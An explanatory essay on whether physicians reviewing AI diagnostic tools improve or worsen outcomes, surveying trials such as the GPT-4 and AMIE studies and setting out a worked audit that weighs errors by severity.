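*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

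On average, people using AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54) but much better than people alone (0.74). The comparison with people alone is more relevant to a hospital that can't use the tool without a physician, but it is easy to overlook in summaries saying that collaboration "made things worse".

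Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%.

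These experiments are a loose guide to hospitals because many participants were students or online workers, and the tasks often had nothing to do with medicine. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether that works better (*g* = 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87).

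Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that report these experiments. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When people saw explanations of the AI's output without feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the interval includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Hospitals still have reason to try giving physicians feedback before concluding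 that their review can't work.

Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 studies in clinical settings, finds that AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but that the pair rarely outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone.

There is much less evidence on LLMs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. In the two that used a composite measure of diagnosis or management, clinicians with an LLM scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, runs from −32 to 41 points, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from the average about what to expect from its own physicians. Clinicians with an LLM did not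 always outperform the LLM alone, and 26–36% of the documentation contained factual errors.

### GPT-4 with and without a physician

The most widely quoted result in the dispute comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

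This is not strong evidence that physicians wasted good advice, because the 92% comes from only three runs of the model on six cases. The model's advantage over physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. The researchers had also refined the model's prompt, while the physicians wrote their own. Only 2 of the 19 available points were for the final diagnosis, so the scores are not the share of correct diagnoses. Most of the other points were for listing evidence for and against each possibility, which a language model can do quickly and at length.

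The trial did not test why the physicians performed worse than the model. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions are still hypotheses.

A later trial suggests that the design of the review matters. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, but their version of GPT-4 could criticise both the physicians' answers and its own. Physicians using it came within about 5 to 8 points of the model alone, compared with 16 in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues tested different physicians a year later, so the new design may not explain the whole improvement.

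GPT-4 also helped physicians choose what to do for a patient, a decision that often has no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. This supports giving physicians the tool, but it doesn't show that they improved on the tool's own answers, because the trial compared them with physicians who didn't have it.

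### When physicians sign off later

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested physician review directly by comparing an AI's work before and after a physician edited it. They modified the AI, called AMIE, to interview patients by text without giving them medical advice. It then drafted a note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. One of 20 experienced primary care physicians later edited the draft and decided whether to send the message. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and independent physicians rated the notes.

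The edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The reviewers did somewhat better when they edited notes by other clinicians, without knowing who had written them. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60 notes by early-career physicians and 10 of 60 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, because AMIE's drafts were better to begin with. Its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two groups of clinicians.

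Average quality may be the wrong measure of a safeguard, though. The reviewers consistently corrected false details in the notes and often added urgent investigations or moved the patient to a higher level of care. One such change could save a life and so matter more than twenty slightly worse lists of diagnoses, which might harm nobody. The researchers did not weigh the edits by how much harm they prevented or caused.

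The arrangement also limited the reviewers, who could approve the message or request another consultation but could not question the patient themselves. Several said they wanted more flexibility. Their edits also served other purposes, such as billing and communication, which the raters may have judged differently. The study is good evidence that late sign-off does not reliably improve an AI's diagnoses, but weaker evidence about whether a physician who sees the patient would improve them.

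### The case for keeping the final say

The main US medical associations want physicians to stay in charge. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist physicians. The American College of Physicians says AI should "complement and not supplant" their decisions. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Most physicians seem to agree. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

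The opposing view has political support. Landi (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

A physician can learn things that aren't in the record by examining the patient, noticing that he looks much sicker than his answers suggest, or hearing from his daughter that he has stopped taking his tablets. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors "given a curated set of facts", but doubts that patients can supply those facts without help. He cites an Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received the written case.

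In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (in Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. A person told of the "worst headache" of someone's life might type only "bad headache", which a real patient would be less likely to do. They also cite a study of real patients, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). At a US virtual urgent care clinic, an AI questioned patients by chat and made recommendations, which physicians could see during a video visit. Expert physicians then rated the AI's and the treating physicians' recommendations for 284 visits: all 199 in which the two differed and a random 85 of the 262 in which they agreed. The researchers weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

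| Rating | AI's recommendations | Physicians' final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful (95% interval) | 2.8% (1.4–5.2) | 4.6% (2.9–7.3) |

Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that physicians did worse than the AI even when they had access to its advice. However, the physicians had to scroll down to find the advice, and nobody knows how many did. The expert raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the company that makes the AI funded the study and helped judge the cases.

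The AI also withheld its recommendations when it could not confidently determine whether a patient needed an emergency department. This excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five, probably including many in which a mistake would have been most dangerous. The study is therefore better evidence for dividing cases between the AI and physicians than for leaving every case to the AI. Physicians adapted better when new information emerged during the visit, while the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines.

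A hospital's tests can find only failures that somebody has thought of or that happen to occur in its sample. A physician may notice an absurd answer that no test anticipated, such as a tool's failure to flag an obviously displaced hip fracture. But people get worse at noticing errors as errors become rarer, so a physician's presence alone does not guarantee that these failures will be caught.

Patients and courts expect a person to explain a decision and answer for it, and a hospital can't discipline or retrain a model as it would a physician. These are good reasons to keep somebody responsible, but they don't justify asking a physician to approve every output if she has no time to check it.

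**Patients' wishes.** Wachter argues that physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will keep valuing that other work. Patients may prefer to discuss a frightening diagnosis with a person even if software would be right slightly more often. In the AMIE study, however, the actors playing patients rated the AI above the clinicians for listening and empathy. The actors were not ill and the conversations were by text, so a hospital should ask its own patients what they prefer.

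Most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite used written cases or simulated patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that better performance on a measurable task may not improve health. He gives the example of the Kenyan trial, in which an LLM aid improved notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. His warning applies equally to trials in which physicians using AI scored well on written cases.

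Newer models have replaced most of those in the studies. Emanuel and colleagues think the studies therefore make AI look worse than it now is, which is probably true of the models' standalone accuracy. They also set aside a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the evidence that physicians make AI's results worse is just as old. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and the 106 experiments all appeared before July of that year. Nobody can infer from these studies how physicians would respond to a much more accurate model.

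Two of the four JAMA authors have commercial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA also has an interest because it represents the physicians whose role is in dispute. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, and a hospital can check much of it on its own cases.

### What an audit can settle

The two sides disagree partly about facts, and many of these will differ between hospitals.

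| Disputed question | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|
| Is the tool as accurate with what patients tell it as with written cases? | Run it on interviews with the hospital's own patients, and have a physician interview the same patients |
| Do physicians correct more of its answers than they spoil? | Compare every answer they change with the true diagnosis |
| Do they catch its gravest errors? | Run a seeded-error test that includes rare, dangerous conditions |
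| Do they use information that the tool lacks? | Have them record the reason for each override, and check which reasons lead to correct decisions |
| Would feedback improve their review? | Tell a random half of them which decisions were right, then test everyone again |
| Do better decisions help patients? | Follow patients' outcomes, in a trial if possible |

The first test is essential for any proposal to use a tool without a physician. If the auditor gives the tool a history that a physician took, the physician has already contributed to the tool's accuracy, and the tool would not have that history if it were used alone.

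Patients can learn from an audit how much accuracy they would give up to have a physician decide, but an audit can't establish how much they should give up or who should answer for a decision. A patient might accept one extra minor error in 1,000 visits to talk to a physician, but not one extra death in 1,000 visits.

### A case in which fewer errors mean more harm

Suppose an urgent care clinic uses an LLM to suggest diagnoses and next steps. The auditor compares three ways of deciding the same 1,000 past cases and sorts the errors by severity. A minor error leads to an unnecessary test or a short delay, a moderate one to avoidable illness or treatment, and a grave one to death or permanent disability. Before seeing the results, the clinic's physicians and a group of patients agree to count a moderate error as 5 minor errors and a grave error as 50 minor errors.

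| | Minor | Moderate | Grave | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 88 | 26 | 6 | 120 | 518 |
| Tool alone | 50 | 12 | 8 | 70 | 510 |
| Physician with the tool | 70 | 17 | 3 | 90 | 305 |

The weighted harm for the physician with the tool, for example, is 70 × 1 + 17 × 5 + 3 × 50 = 305. Physician review adds 20 errors to the tool's total but reduces the grave ones from 8 to 3, so it lowers the weighted harm by 40%. An auditor who counted errors without weighting them would wrongly conclude that physicians make the tool's decisions worse, because the tool alone makes the fewest errors.

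This result depends on the weights. If a grave error counts as much as *w* minor ones, the tool alone causes 110 + 8*w* units of harm and the physician with the tool causes 155 + 3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 9, so the physician's review reduces total harm if a death or permanent disability is worse than nine unnecessary tests.

The result also depends on a few cases. Suppose the physicians corrected 6 of the tool's 8 grave errors and introduced 1 of their own. If their review made no difference to grave errors, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1, in either direction, would still occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The auditor should therefore test more patients with dangerous conditions before relying on this result. Testing on past cases may also underestimate the physicians' performance, because they could not examine these patients.

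The auditor next checks which types of case have the grave errors. Seven of the tool's eight grave errors occurred among the 200 patients who had a warning sign, such as chest pain, breathlessness or sudden weakness.

| | Physician with the tool: errors (grave) | Weighted harm | Tool alone: errors (grave) | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients with a warning sign | 19 (2) | 137 | 22 (7) | 385 |
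| 800 other patients | 71 (1) | 168 | 48 (1) | 125 |

If physicians reviewed only the patients with a warning sign, the clinic would make 67 errors, with a weighted harm of 262. This looks better than using the tool alone or reviewing every case, and physicians would have more time for the patients who need them most.

But the improvement over reviewing everyone is only 43 units, so one more grave error would cancel it. With one grave error among the 800 other patients, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the tool's true rate of such errors is below about 0.6%, or nearly five in 800. Someone also has to sort the patients correctly. If the LLM takes the history and never asks about chest pain, a patient with a heart attack could end up in the group that no physician sees.

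The auditor could reasonably recommend that physicians spend more time on patients with a warning sign and, for now, keep reviewing the others. The clinic can then collect more cases to find out how reliably the warning sign sorts patients.

### Matching the findings to a verdict

The same comparisons can support different recommendations for different types of case.

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
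| Physicians with the tool cause less weighted harm than physicians alone or the tool alone, and they catch most of its grave errors | Keep the arrangement |
| Physicians do better with the tool than without it, but reject much of its correct advice or adopt many of its errors | Change how or when they review, then test again |
| The tool makes physicians worse at a recognisable type of case | Limit the tool to other cases and leave these to physicians alone |
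| Physicians do worse with the tool overall, even after changes to the review, or it falls below a hard-stop threshold | Withdraw the tool |
| For some type of case, the tool alone causes less weighted harm than physicians with it, and a large sample rules out too many grave errors | Recommend the tool alone for those cases, if the law allows it |

Changing how physicians review the AI's advice is usually worth trying before more drastic steps. If physicians reject correct advice, the hospital could show them the evidence behind it and later tell them whether their diagnosis or the aid's was correct. If they adopt wrong advice, the hospital could have them record their own opinion before seeing the aid's, or give them more time.

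Limiting the tool helps only if physicians do better without it in the excluded cases. If they make the same errors as the tool, removing it ends the false reassurance but not their own mistakes, so the hospital also needs a second physician or another diagnostic test. Amoei and colleagues recommend a stricter limit on shared errors when the harm is serious, so a tool could pass for sore throats and fail for chest pain.

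A hospital can also divide cases by the AI's confidence. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team took part in the experiment with 227 radiologists, proposes that AI handle the cases in which its confidence is high and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes the proposal, which resembles the policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated from the same experiment. Dividing cases this way works only if the tool is rarely wrong when its confidence is high, so the auditor should measure its grave errors in those cases separately. She should also test the physicians on the remaining cases, which will be harder than their usual mix.

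Most hospitals could not act on a recommendation to use the tool alone today. Regulation and liability are generally based on having a supervising clinician, and US insurers have no payment category for care without one. Emanuel and Wachter disagree about the physician's future role, but both want a way to authorise systems that work without a clinician. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that they and Alon Bergman call for a licensing regime similar to the one for doctors. Until one exists, a hospital can run the tool in silent mode and compare its decisions with the physicians'. This would also provide the large samples needed to decide whether to recommend using the tool alone.

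The results will often fit more than one row of the table because the confidence intervals are too wide. The auditor should then say that the evidence does not yet support a verdict and state how many more cases are needed. In the meantime, the hospital can restrict the tool to cases in which an error would do little harm and a physician would have time to correct it.
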